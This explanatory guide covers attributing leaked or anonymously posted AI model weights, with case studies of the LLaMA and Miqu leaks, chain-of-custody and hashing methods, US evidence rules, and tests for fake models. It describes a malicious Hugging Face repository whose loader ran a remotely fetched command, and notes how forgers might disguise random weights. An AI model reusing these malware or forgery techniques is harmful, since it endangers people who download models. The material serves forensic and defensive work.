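# Attributing leaked or anonymously published model weights to their developer

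## What attribution has to establish, and two leaks that show it

Attributing an AI model means establishing who trained it, what they built it from, and whether the files are what the person who posted them says they are. This is needed when a model turns up somewhere its developer did not put it, such as a forum, a file-sharing network or a seized disk, or when someone publishes a model anonymously. A company may want to know whether the model is its own, and a government may want to know whether a foreign laboratory is further along than it has admitted.

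A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, which the model's code uses to make each prediction. The largest version of LLaMA, which Meta introduced in 2023, has 65 billion weights. Weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with a copy can run the model, rename it or alter it without the developer's help, so a file's name is weak evidence of who developed the model.

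Training takes weeks or months, and developers save the weights at intervals. Each saved copy is called a *checkpoint*. One project can produce many checkpoints, and the public may have seen one or none of them.

A *base model* is one that a developer trained from scratch. A *derivative* is made by changing existing weights, whether by further training, by merging them with another model's or by editing them directly. (Further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples is called *fine-tuning*.) A model's *lineage* is the chain of models from which its weights descend. In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model picks up the existing model's behaviour but receives none of its weights, so the existing model is not part of its lineage. Two models can therefore produce very similar text without sharing an ancestor.

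### Five questions in one

"Whose model is this?" runs together at least five questions, and good evidence on one of them may be worthless on the next.

1. Which checkpoint is it? The files may hold a developer's current product, or an experiment that the developer abandoned a year ago.
2. What does it descend from? It may be a base model, or a derivative several steps removed from one.
3. Which organization trained it? For a derivative there may be several, each responsible for a different stretch of the training.
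4. Who released the files? An employee, a customer, a thief and the developer itself are all possible.
5. Does a state stand behind the trainer? A company's address does not answer this. The question is about money, direction and control, and most of the evidence lies outside the files.

Two leaks less than a year apart show how far the answers can separate.

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. It released the weights under a noncommercial license, and only to applicants it approved case by case from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Approved applicants received a link and downloaded the files.

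About a week later, a user with the handle "llamanon" posted a torrent of LLaMA on the technology board of 4chan, an anonymous message forum. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to a Thursday evening, Indian time, while CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to Friday, 3 March.

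Someone then opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's files, on Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, suggesting that Meta save bandwidth by adding the torrent link. The request also included the web form researchers had been using to apply for access, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the application process. A second pull request linked to a torrent with an alternate set of weights. At least two packages were therefore soon circulating under the same name, so although the developer was never in doubt, anyone with a copy had reason to ask which package it was.

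It was never in doubt that the leaked LLaMA weights were Meta's. Meta had announced the model days before, which made the claim plausible, but a mistake by the leaker provided much better evidence. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes as shawwn (2023), started downloading the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, Presser found a working download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link downloaded LLaMA directly from Meta, far faster than the torrent. Presser announced the find on Twitter, and Meta shut the link off within about two hours, a sign that Meta controlled it. By then Presser had all four models, about 235 billion bytes, and soon put up a copy for others.

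Presser also compared that copy with the torrent. Torrent software checks every piece of a file against a checksum, a short number computed from the contents, before sharing it. According to shawwn's *llama-dl*, the notes to Presser's download tool, the software began sharing the copy immediately, which meant that every file was identical. Meta's own link had delivered the same bytes that 4chan users were passing around. This is about as strong as attribution evidence gets, and analysts will rarely have it.

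Someone who expected a leading laboratory's model to impress at first try might have dismissed the genuine LLaMA leak as a fake. In the first days, the consensus on Twitter was that the model's output was poor, and Presser had begun to suspect it was a dud. The problem was in Meta's sample code for generating text. Its settings made the choice of words too random and included no penalty for repetition, so the model kept repeating itself. Once those settings were changed, Presser found the output very close to that of DaVinci, OpenAI's GPT-3 model.

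Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told Vice, in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. Meanwhile, Meta sent takedown requests. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, posted a notice in which Meta called one user's copy an unauthorized distribution of its property. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta identified LLaMA as its own and asked GitHub to cut off Presser's download tool. GitHub applied the notice to the tool and all the copies other users had made, 403 repositories altogether.

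Two accounts differ on what could identify the leaker. Analytics India Magazine reported that Meta had put a unique identifier code in the leaked model to track down leakers. Presser said the identifying item was a personal download link, in a script distributed with the weights. On either account, Meta could probably look up the recipient. Presser assumed that Meta kept a list of the links it had issued and needed only to find the match. Presser also thought an approved outsider was a likelier source than a Meta employee, since Meta was sending links to hand-picked outside researchers. This is sensible, but it is a guess about Meta's procedures. Even a match would identify only the person who received the link, who may have shared it or lost control of it.

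Outsiders could say with near certainty who had trained LLaMA, but they had only a forum handle for the person who released it. In a US Senate letter (2023) of 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria. A month later, Kadrey, Silverman and Golden (2023) opened their copyright suit against Meta with *Complaint*, which alleged that the company had not disclosed who had received the models or what role, if any, it had played in the leak.

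### Miqu, January 2024

In the second case, the weights appeared without a named developer. On or about 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded files labelled miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The files were quantized, meaning they stored each weight with fewer bits to save space. The uploader explained almost nothing about the model except that it used the same prompt format as the models of Mistral, an AI company in Paris. (A prompt format, or chat template, is the set of fixed markers that separates the user's text from the model's.) On the same day, an anonymous 4chan user, possibly Miqu Dev, posted a link to the files.

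People tried the model, found it surprisingly good and started guessing where it came from. AI News' *miqu-1-70b*, a digest of discussions among AI developers, recorded three theories. Miqu might be a leaked copy of Mistral Medium, a strong model that Mistral offered only through an online service. It might be a distillation of that model, which anyone with access to the service could have attempted. Or it might be a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, whose weights Meta had published in July 2023.

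Second State (2024), a software company that wrote about the model that week, gave three reasons for attributing it to Mistral. The first was the name Miqu, read as "mi" for Mistral and "qu" for quantized. The second was the prompt format, and the third was the model's scores. One user had run MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, and Miqu placed right behind Mistral Medium.

None of this evidence was strong. The name and the remark about the format both came from the uploader, the one person with an obvious opportunity to mislead. A prankster with a good fine-tune of Llama 2 could have written the same page. The scores were independent of the uploader, but they fitted a leak and a successful distillation about equally well. They were also mixed. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* noted that Miqu beat Mistral Medium on some tests. The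 label gave the Llama 2 theory some support, since "70b" stands for 70 billion weights, the size of Llama 2's largest version. But a developer who builds a model from scratch can choose the same size.

Users also disagreed about who had leaked the model. Some suspected Mistral of doing it on purpose, because the company often released models without fanfare and had put out its previous one, Mixtral, as a bare torrent. Others suspected an employee or a customer acting alone.

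On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, responded on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. (A watermark is a mark that a developer deliberately plants in a model.) Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2 as soon as it had its full computing cluster, to start work quickly with a few selected customers. That training ended on the day the company released Mistral 7B, its first language model.

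If Mensch's account is right, and it would be an odd thing to invent, Meta trained the original model and Mistral trained it further. Mistral's training was heavy enough that Mensch called it "pretraining", the word developers normally use for the long first stage of building a model. A customer's employee then leaked it. People had spent three days arguing over whether the model came from Mistral or was Llama 2. Both theories were then right, since Mistral did the latest training on a model descended from Llama 2.

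One of the five questions stayed partly open. Second State reported that many readers took the post as a subtle confirmation that Miqu was Mistral Medium, and AI News later described Miqu as an early checkpoint of that model. But Mensch had written only of "an old model", so the link between the leaked files and the product customers were paying for is inferred from that phrase and the similar scores. Mensch also did not name the customer or the employee who leaked the model.

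Mistral also did not send legal notices. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", and The Decoder saw no sign that the company planned to have the files removed. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion thread on the same page, one user asked for the files to be removed out of respect for Mistral, and others replied that they would upload them again.

By then another user, 152334H, had converted the quantized files into a format that is easier to train and merge. The model card *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a larger model that a further user made from that conversion by stacking three overlapping blocks of Miqu's layers (0 to 40, 20 to 60 and 40 to 80). Its credits list Mistral's unreleased original, the leaked upload and the conversion separately, which is good practice, but they do not mention Llama 2. Someone who found this model without its credits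 would have to trace it back through the merge, the conversion, the leak and Mistral's training to reach Meta.

### The order of work

An analyst who receives unknown files first preserves them, because careless copying or conversion can permanently destroy evidence. The analyst then examines the files directly before testing the model's behaviour, because behavioural tests need more interpretation and distillation can make one model behave like another. Claims by people, including the developer, come last because they are easiest to judge against evidence already gathered. In the table below, a tokenizer is the component that splits text into the numbered pieces a model takes as input and produces as output.

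| Step | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the files and record their source | That every later test ran on the same files | Who made them |
| Check that they hold a trained model | Whether there is anything to attribute | Whose it is |
| Read the tokenizer and chat template | Which family of models the files resemble | Whether that family's developer was involved, since others can reuse both |
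| Compare the weights with those of known models | Descent from a model whose weights the analyst has | Who did any later training |
| Compare outputs with models whose weights are secret | Close resemblance to a particular service | Whether shared weights or distillation explains it |
| Date the training from what the model knows | A date before which training cannot have finished | Which developer was at work then |
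| Examine censorship and refusals | Whether the training reflects one country's rules | Which organization trained it, and whether a state directed the work |
| Look for forgery and question the developer | Whether planted clues or a credible admission change the picture | Often the leaker's name |
| Weigh everything together | How confident a conclusion the evidence supports | Whatever the evidence never touched |

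Before Mensch's post, an analyst using these steps could probably have linked Miqu to Llama 2, because Meta had published Llama 2's weights and the analyst could have compared the two. Mistral's involvement would have been harder to establish. Outsiders could query Mistral Medium but didn't have its weights, so at best they could have shown that the models resembled each other, which distillation might also explain. Tracing the leak to the customer's employee would have required a different watermark in each customer's copy, and only Mistral would have known how to read it.

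## Securing the files and keeping a chain of custody

An analyst can defend a test result only by showing that the tested files are the same ones that were originally found. This requires a *chain of custody*, a record of who held the files, when, and what each person did to them. The chain is easy to break by accident with model weights, because many tools for running models also convert, rename or re-save the files.

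### Capturing the files

If the files are on a website or a torrent, the analyst should first save the page that offers them, including the post, the uploader's handle and the comments, since the uploader or the site may delete it within hours. The log should give the web address, the time in UTC, and the program used for the download. News outlets gave two different dates for the LLaMA torrent, and a saved copy of the post with its timestamp would have settled which was right. The analyst should then download every file, including small ones that look like clutter, because one of those in the LLaMA torrent contained the leaker's personal download link. Torrent programs normally upload pieces to strangers while they download, so an analyst who doesn't want to spread a leaked model has to turn uploading off first.

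The examiner connects a seized disk through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read a disk but not change it. The examiner then copies the whole disk, because deleted checkpoints, training scripts and system logs may survive outside the model's folder. If the machine is still running, switching it off can permanently lock an encrypted disk or erase weights held only in memory. Whether to switch it off depends on the case, so the examiner records the decision and the reason for it.

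Anyone who intercepts weights in transit should keep the raw recording of the network traffic and rebuild the files from a copy of it. If the recording is missing packets, the rebuilt file will have gaps, and whoever rebuilds it should note them in the log.

From here the procedure is the same for all three:

1. Hash every file before opening any of them (the next part explains hashing).
2. Put the original on storage that blocks later changes, and keep a second copy somewhere else.
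3. Work only on copies, and check each copy's hash before using it.
4. Log every transfer, with the giver, the receiver, the time, the hashes and the purpose.

Three standards apply to securing the files and recording custody. ISO/IEC 27037 is the international guideline on identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. Under it, handlers should document their work well enough for an outsider to assess it. NIST SP 800-86, from the US standards agency, divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting, which is a useful reminder to finish collecting before anyone runs the model. The Berkeley Protocol, from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, covers material that investigators find on the open internet, so it is the closest fit for a model posted on a public forum. All three were first published before the LLaMA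 leak, and weights differ from other digital evidence mainly in their size.

### Hashing

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of one weight unpredictably changes about half the bits of the hash. No published method can make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one, so in practice comparing hashes is as good as comparing the files byte by byte. For the older, weaker functions MD5 and SHA-1, researchers have made pairs of different files that share a hash, so a forger could prepare an innocent version and an altered version together and swap them later.

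Most of the time spent hashing goes to reading the data. Hashing 7.72 terabytes of weights on a drive that reads 2 gigabytes per second takes 7,720 ÷ 2 = 3,860 seconds, or about 64 minutes, if the processor keeps up. On an ordinary hard disk reading 0.2 gigabytes per second, it takes nearly 11 hours. Each full check of each copy takes that long again.

This is one reason to hash the pieces separately. Developers split large models into *shards*, files of a few gigabytes each. At 5 gigabytes per shard, 7.72 terabytes is 1,544 shards, and the fast drive can recheck one of them in 2.5 seconds. If one shard is damaged, an analyst with separate hashes can identify it and show that the other 1,543 are intact, whereas a single hash for the whole set would only let the analyst detect that something had changed.

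The analyst also needs a hash for the whole set, to show that nobody has added, removed or swapped a shard. A *Merkle tree* provides one without reading the data again. A program joins the shard hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which turns 1,544 hashes into 772. It repeats this, carrying any unpaired hash up to the next level, until a single hash, the root, remains after 11 rounds. To prove later that a shard belonged to the set, the analyst needs that shard, the root and at most 11 other hashes (352 bytes). An analyst who can't lawfully publish leaked weights can therefore publish the 64-character root on the day of capture and prove afterwards what the capture contained. A file's hash covers only its contents, so the analyst should include each shard's name and position when building the tree.

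If a file's hash matches the one recorded on the day of capture, the file has not changed since. A match with the hash of a published file shows that the two files are identical, which identifies the checkpoint. Neither match shows who trained the model, because anyone can download Meta's weights and post them under a new name without changing the hash. Identifying the developer depends on what is known about the published copy. An unreleased model usually has no published hash to compare, although a developer could check the hash against its private records.

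A failed match is also weak evidence, because saving identical weights in another format, or splitting them into shards of a different size, changes every file's hash. An analyst can partly avoid this problem by also hashing each *tensor*, one of the named blocks of numbers that make up a model, because re-sharding can leave those blocks unchanged. The documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing*, a tool that hashes and signs models, mentions tensors as a possible unit, but the tool so far handles only files and slices of files.

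### Dating the files from public records

Hashes can also show that files existed by a certain date. A torrent's *info-hash* is a hash of its list of contents, which includes file names, sizes and hashes of the data. If a forum post from a known day includes the info-hash, and the files an analyst downloads match it, those files existed by that day, because the uploader needed them to compute the info-hash. Older torrents use SHA-1, which has the weakness described above, and newer ones use SHA-256. The "creation date" inside a torrent file is much weaker evidence. The uploader's software fills it in, and the info-hash doesn't cover it, so anyone can edit it without leaving a trace.

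Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub keep files in Git, a system that records each set of changes as a *commit*. Git computes a commit's ID from the files and the ID of the commit before it, so nobody can alter an old file without changing every later ID. For very large files, Git usually stores a small pointer containing the file's SHA-256 hash and size, so the commit ID also covers the weights. But the uploader's computer supplies the commit's date, and a repository's owner can replace the whole history. An analyst should therefore look for a record of the ID that the owner doesn't control, such as an archived page, another user's download log or a dated discussion that quotes it.

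These methods give only the latest date by which the files could have been created. If the files existed by 3 March, training may have finished that week or a year earlier.

### Signed releases

A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer makes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing models, developed by an industry group on open-source software security. The signing program lists every file in the release with its hash, including the tokenizer and configuration files, and signs the whole list. To verify the release, a user's program hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. If they match and the signature is valid, the holder of the key signed exactly these files. The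 signer may not have trained the model, however, because people can sign a model they downloaded.

Leaked weights will normally come without a signature. Developers sign what they release, and a leaked checkpoint may never have been prepared for release. If the developer does sign internal checkpoints, the signature is in a separate file that the leaker can leave out. The leaker can't make a new signature in the developer's name without the private key, and signing in their own name would identify them. A fake would also lack a valid developer's signature, so a missing signature doesn't help distinguish a leak from a fake. A valid developer's signature would be unusually strong evidence that the weights are the developer's, and the main alternative to rule out would be a stolen key.

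Analysts can sign their own captures. *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the signing tool's page on the Python software index PyPI, describes an option that ties the signature to an online identity and records the signing in a public log. The log dates the list of hashes independently of the analyst's notes. It also makes the identity public, so an investigator who is working quietly may prefer to sign with a private key and establish the date another way.

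### Files that attack the analyst

Model files often come with programs, and opening the files can run code. PyTorch, the software most developers use for training, long saved weights in a format called pickle. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of their layout, but a repository that uses it can still include a harmful script alongside the weights.

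HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes such a case. On 7 May 2026 the security company found a repository that imitated Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release, and copied OpenAI's description nearly word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run start.bat or loader.py. The loader printed fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested that it verified checksums. The function instead fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows the result was a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

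The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names following two patterns that looked automatically generated. Popularity is therefore very weak evidence that a model is genuine. HiddenLayer also found a near-identical loader in six repositories on another account, whose names included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a supposed distillation of Claude. People looking for a leaked model are an obvious target for the same trick.

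A casual check would have missed this attack. The attackers could change the command on the outside website without touching the repository, so the files' effect could change while their hashes stayed the same. A test run that shows nothing wrong is also weak evidence of safety. The command failed silently on Linux and macOS, and the final program looked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine, the isolated environment in which researchers usually test suspicious files.

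It is safer to read the scripts before running anything. Martinez (2026), in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face*, suggests searching them for code that contacts the network, starts other programs or loads pickle files. Martinez also recommends turning off the setting that lets a repository run its own code, fixing the download to one commit, and loading the model for the first time in a container with no network access. The article's sample command tries to install software after cutting the network, which won't work, so the software has to be in the container beforehand. Malware that controls the analyst's machine could also alter both the evidence and the custody log, so the original files and the log belong on a different machine.

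Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer had published the SHA-256 hashes of the harmful files, so anyone who kept a copy can still check whether it is the same malware.

### What US courts require

Custody records matter most when someone disputes them, and in a US federal court the first dispute is likely to be over authenticity. Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2017), in *Authenticating Digital Evidence*, explain that Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party offering it says it is. This can be testimony from a witness with knowledge, circumstantial evidence, or proof that a process gives accurate results. The standard is low, but how hard it is to meet depends on the claim. A good capture log can support the claim that a particular account posted these files on 3 March, but the claim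 that they are a particular company's weights needs the rest of the attribution.

Two additions to Rule 902, in force since December 2017, let some witnesses authenticate digital evidence in writing instead of testifying. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives an example of Rule 902(14), which covers copied data. One technician copies a suspect's phone in San Diego and checks the copy by its hash, and a second examines only the copy in Atlanta. Both would otherwise have to testify, but the rule lets the first certify the copy in writing if the other side gets notice and doesn't dispute the process. Rule 902(13) does the same for records that a system generates automatically. The article's example is the Windows log of USB drives connected to a computer, which in a leak case might show when someone plugged in the drive used to take the weights.

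The possibility of tampering is not enough for an objection. But a certificate can't be used to introduce an expert's opinion in a criminal trial. In the same article's example of a drug test, the prosecution can certify the machine's printed result, but the chemist who interprets it has to appear in person. By the same logic, a certificate could establish that two sets of weights have the same hashes, but an analyst who concludes that a particular company trained them should expect to testify and face cross-examination.

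Some attribution evidence will itself be AI output, such as a program's report of how closely an unknown model's writing resembles a known one's. Proposed Rule 707, which the judiciary's advisory committee on evidence published in August 2025, would have held "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to the reliability tests that Rule 702 sets for expert witnesses. The committee's chair, Furman (2026), wrote in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being. It redrafted the text to cover only artificial intelligence, to require an expert in all but exceptional cases, and to require notice to the other side. It planned to consult technical experts in the autumn.

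Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. U.S. Courts (2026) still listed it as under consideration in September. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a lawyers' group's paper, describes an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin wrote in an abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that the proposal had not survived public comment. His description fits the published wording, but the committee still had its redraft.

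This matters less for an analyst who testifies as an expert, because Rule 702 already requires experts to show that their AI tools are reliable. The notes to the redraft are still a useful guide to what a judge might ask. They suggest checking whether the method has been validated in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether anyone independent of the method's developer has evaluated it.

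The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. The challenger would first have to present evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft might not cover a typical forged model, since a forger could fine-tune or edit a real one.

### Where the chain breaks

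The analyst's record begins when the analyst captures the files, so if they came through an anonymous intermediary, their earlier history is undocumented. In the Miqu case, good records could have shown that a set of files was the one "Miqu Dev" uploaded, but not that it was the set Mistral gave its customer. Someone in between could have trained the model further, removed files or planted a misleading clue, and careful record-keeping afterwards would not reveal it.

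A re-upload has a new date and account name, and the uploader may have dropped the original description or the small files that accompanied the weights. The analyst should look for the earliest surviving copy and compare its hashes with those of the re-upload. If they match, the weights are intact and only the context is missing.

Converting the files before they are captured does more damage, because it changes the bytes and can discard information. Miqu was already quantized when it reached the public, so the hashes of its files could not match those of any full-precision checkpoint at Mistral. The later conversion to a format that is easier to train changed the bytes again. An analyst who has a copy of the suspected original can sometimes convert it with the same version of the program and the same settings, then check whether the result matches the captured files. This works only if the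 program gives the same output every time.

It helps to have a second person download the files independently, on a different computer and network. If both copies have the same hashes, a corrupted download is very unlikely, and it is hard to argue that either person doctored the evidence. If the hashes differ, the shard list shows which files don't match. The uploader may have replaced a file between the two downloads, or two packages may be circulating under one name, as happened with LLaMA.

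A second capture is more valuable the earlier its route separated from the first one's. Two downloads from the same Hugging Face page share everything that happened before the upload, including any tampering. The match between the two LLaMA copies was convincing because one came from the 4chan torrent and the other directly from Meta.

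## Checking that the files hold a trained model, and what conversion has erased

Files published as model weights could be arbitrary numbers, so an analyst checks that they hold a trained model before trying to identify the developer. The quickest tests take minutes and need only a small part of the files. Running the model is more informative, but a large model may need more hardware than the analyst has.

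### Shapes, sizes and empty models

A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape (its number of rows and columns) and data type (how each number is stored). Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains that a program can fetch this list with small requests, without downloading the weights. GGUF, a format popular for running models on home computers, has a similar list, and Hugging Face's *@huggingface/gguf* documents a command that prints it.

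The analyst compares the list of tensors with the configuration file, which gives the number of layers, their width and the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and a width of 8,192, the table that turns tokens into numbers should have 131,072 rows and 8,192 columns. Each tensor should also take up as many bytes as its shape and data type require.

Files can pass all of these checks without containing a trained model. A user called tsfrm made *vacuum-16t*, a model with 16.5 trillion weights, all zero, to reach the top of Hugging Face's ranking by size. The site calculated the size from the file headers, which were accurate, without reading the data. According to the notes to *leviathan-19t*, an even larger empty model, safetensors rejects files with missing data or overlapping tensors, so every byte has to exist. Solenopsisbot's *NullNet Mini* reached 1.2 quadrillion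 weights with 10,000 identical copies of one file.

Empty models are easy to expose because Hugging Face's storage system transfers and stores identical blocks of data only once. Uploading the 8.25 terabytes of vacuum-16t took about 692 kilobytes of traffic. In *Spam*, Anuragog311 complained that another repository was wasting thousands of gigabytes, and the repository's maker replied that its nearly 10 terabytes of zeros occupied 28 megabytes on the servers. An analyst can run the same test locally by hashing the files in small blocks and counting repeats. Trained weights contain almost no long repeats, but neither do random numbers, so a file of random numbers would also pass.

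### Measuring how well the model predicts text

The best test is to give the model ordinary text and measure its *loss*. At each point in the text, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and drops the minus sign. The loss is the average of these values over the whole text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

An untrained model spreads probability almost evenly over its vocabulary. Its loss is then close to the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, as *Train It & Run for Real*, Tenstorrent's tutorial on building a small model, points out. With 131,072 tokens, that is ln(131,072) = 11.78. Large trained models usually score around 2 on everyday English, a loss that random weights would not reach by chance and that corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14 percent.

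Measuring loss is also safer than judging a few samples of the model's writing. The genuine LLaMA seemed defective because of bad sampling settings, which do not affect the loss. A bug in the model's code does affect it, so a loss near 11.78 may mean that the analyst has loaded good weights incorrectly. A low loss shows that the files hold a trained model, though it may be a public one under a new name.

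An analyst can still run this test on a model too large to load all at once, because its layers work in sequence and can be loaded one at a time. The analyst loads the first layer, passes several thousand tokens through it, saves the output, then loads the next layer and uses that output as its input. Each full pass reads every file, which takes about as long as hashing them. One pass is enough to measure the loss, but generating text this way would be too slow to be practical, since every new token needs another pass.

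### Telling trained weights from random ones

An analyst can look for signs of training in the weights without running the model. Most weights are in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A matrix stretches inputs more in some directions than in others, and its *singular values* measure the stretching along a set of perpendicular directions. Standard software can compute them from the table alone.

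A large matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero has no dominant direction, and its singular values fall within a predictable range, which the mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out in 1967. If the matrix has m rows and n columns, with m at least n, and its entries have standard deviation σ, nearly all its singular values lie between σ(√m − √n) and σ(√m + √n). For 8,192 rows, 2,048 columns and σ = 0.02, the range is about 0.9 to 2.7.

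The Marchenko–Pastur law also gives the shape of the distribution inside the band. If s is a singular value, x = s²/m and q = n/m, the density of x is

√((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πσ²qx), where a = σ²(1 − √q)² and b = σ²(1 + √q)².

Training changes many weights in a coordinated way, which pushes some singular values out of the band. Suppose each row and each column of the example matrix is assigned a sign, and training adds 0.002 to the weights whose row and column signs match and subtracts 0.002 from the rest. Each change is only a tenth of σ, so a histogram of the weights would look almost the same. But the pattern alone has a singular value of 0.002 × √(8,192 × 2,048) = 8.2, three times the top of the band. Real training adds many such patterns of different strengths.

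Real weights don't exactly follow the textbook assumptions, so it helps to build a baseline from the file itself. The analyst randomly shuffles all the entries of a matrix, which keeps every number but destroys any pattern across rows and columns, and then recomputes the singular values. If the largest ones drop sharply, the original matrix had structure, but if they barely move, it is hard to distinguish from noise.

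One matrix that looks like noise proves little, because training may have barely changed that part of the model. If every large matrix in a supposedly finished model looks like noise, the model is almost certainly fake. Patterns in the matrices are weaker evidence that the model is real, since a forger who knows about this test can add them to random numbers with a few lines of code. Those added patterns won't make the model predict text, so the model's loss on text is better evidence.

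### Copied and generated blocks

A forger who wants a bigger model may repeat parts of a smaller one. Exact copies have the same hash, so an analyst who hashes each tensor separately will find them. If the forger adds a little noise to hide the copying, the hashes differ but the copies remain correlated. The correlation between two unrelated random tensors of 33 million weights is typically about 1/√33,000,000, or 0.00017, so even a correlation of 0.01 would need an explanation.

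Repeated layers may have an innocent explanation. The 103-billion-weight merge of Miqu has 120 layers, of which only 80 are distinct, and its maker published the recipe in *miqu 1 103b GGUF*. Some developers also begin training a model with several copies of one block, which become different as training continues.

Generated numbers can leave even clearer evidence. Software usually computes "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same program with the same seed produces the same sequence. Someone who believes that part of a model came from a generator can therefore prove it by publishing the program, its version, the seed, any rounding applied afterwards and the position in the file. Others can then regenerate the numbers and compare them with the file.

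The match has to be long, because a person who tries all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds should expect about one to reproduce any given four bytes by chance. A match over a thousand bytes can't be chance, but it would apply only to the tensors that matched. Developers use the same generators to set a model's starting weights, so an isolated match could be a part that training never changed. Matches in the main matrices of a model near the end of training would be very hard to explain innocently.

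### The numbat repository

An alleged leak in the autumn of 2026 shows how much file arithmetic can establish. The uploader, burner22, said the files in *numbat*, a Hugging Face repository, held a checkpoint of Anthropic's next large model. Burner22 said it was saved at step 1,830,000 of a planned 1.96 million or so, about 93 percent of the way through the first stage of training. The model supposedly had about 14 trillion weights. For comparison, NVIDIA (2026) gave 1.65 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model that it converted in August.

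The Chinese news site 凤凰网 presented the leak as fact in the headline of its 3 November article, *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！6个月内杀死视频、图像模型* (2026), but acknowledged in the text that nobody had independently verified the weights as Anthropic's.

The files were supposedly in NVFP4, an NVIDIA format that stores each weight in 4 bits and adds a one-byte scale for every 16 weights. In the decoding code of *mold-ai-inference 0.13.1*, a matrix with N rows and K columns becomes a packed tensor of N × K/2 bytes and a scale tensor of N × K/16 bytes. Each weight therefore takes 1/2 + 1/16 = 0.5625 bytes. The uploader gave a total of 7,720,300,817,720 bytes, and dividing by 0.5625 gives 13.7 trillion weights, which fits "about 14 trillion".

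This is an upper limit, because developers usually keep some tensors at higher precision. *Behemoth-128B-v3*, an ordinary NVFP4 model with 125 billion weights, should take 70.3 gigabytes by the same calculation but takes 75.0, because its maker left the vocabulary table and the output layer at 16 bits.

Hugging Face displayed a size of 6.8 trillion for numbat, about half the uploader's figure of 13.7 trillion. This doesn't show that the model is fake, because a program that counts each packed byte as one weight will miss half the weights. Genuine models are also undercounted this way. vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* gives that model's size as 671 billion weights, but Hugging Face displays 397 billion for NVIDIA's NVFP4 version.

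The two cases don't match perfectly. The site seems to include the scales in its count for NVIDIA's repository. That gives 671 × 0.5625 = 377 billion, and tensors kept at higher precision could plausibly account for the other 20 billion. By the same rule, numbat should show nearly 7.7 trillion. A count of 6.8 trillion would require about 0.9 trillion weights stored at 16 bits, and the true total would then be about 11.4 trillion. NVIDIA's repository also lists F8_E4M3, the usual data type for NVFP4 scales, while numbat lists only BF16, F32 and U8. The uploader may have stored the scales as plain bytes (U8), and the site may have left them out of its count. Checking the headers would settle this. Until someone does, the gap is unexplained, but it isn't evidence of forgery.

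The other sizes are plausible. The 772 shards average 10.0 gigabytes, and the uploader said each was under 10.6. Numbat is supposedly a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. With 114 layers of 1,225 experts, including one per layer that every token uses, it would have 139,650 experts. If they hold nearly all the weights, each has about 98 million, a reasonable size.

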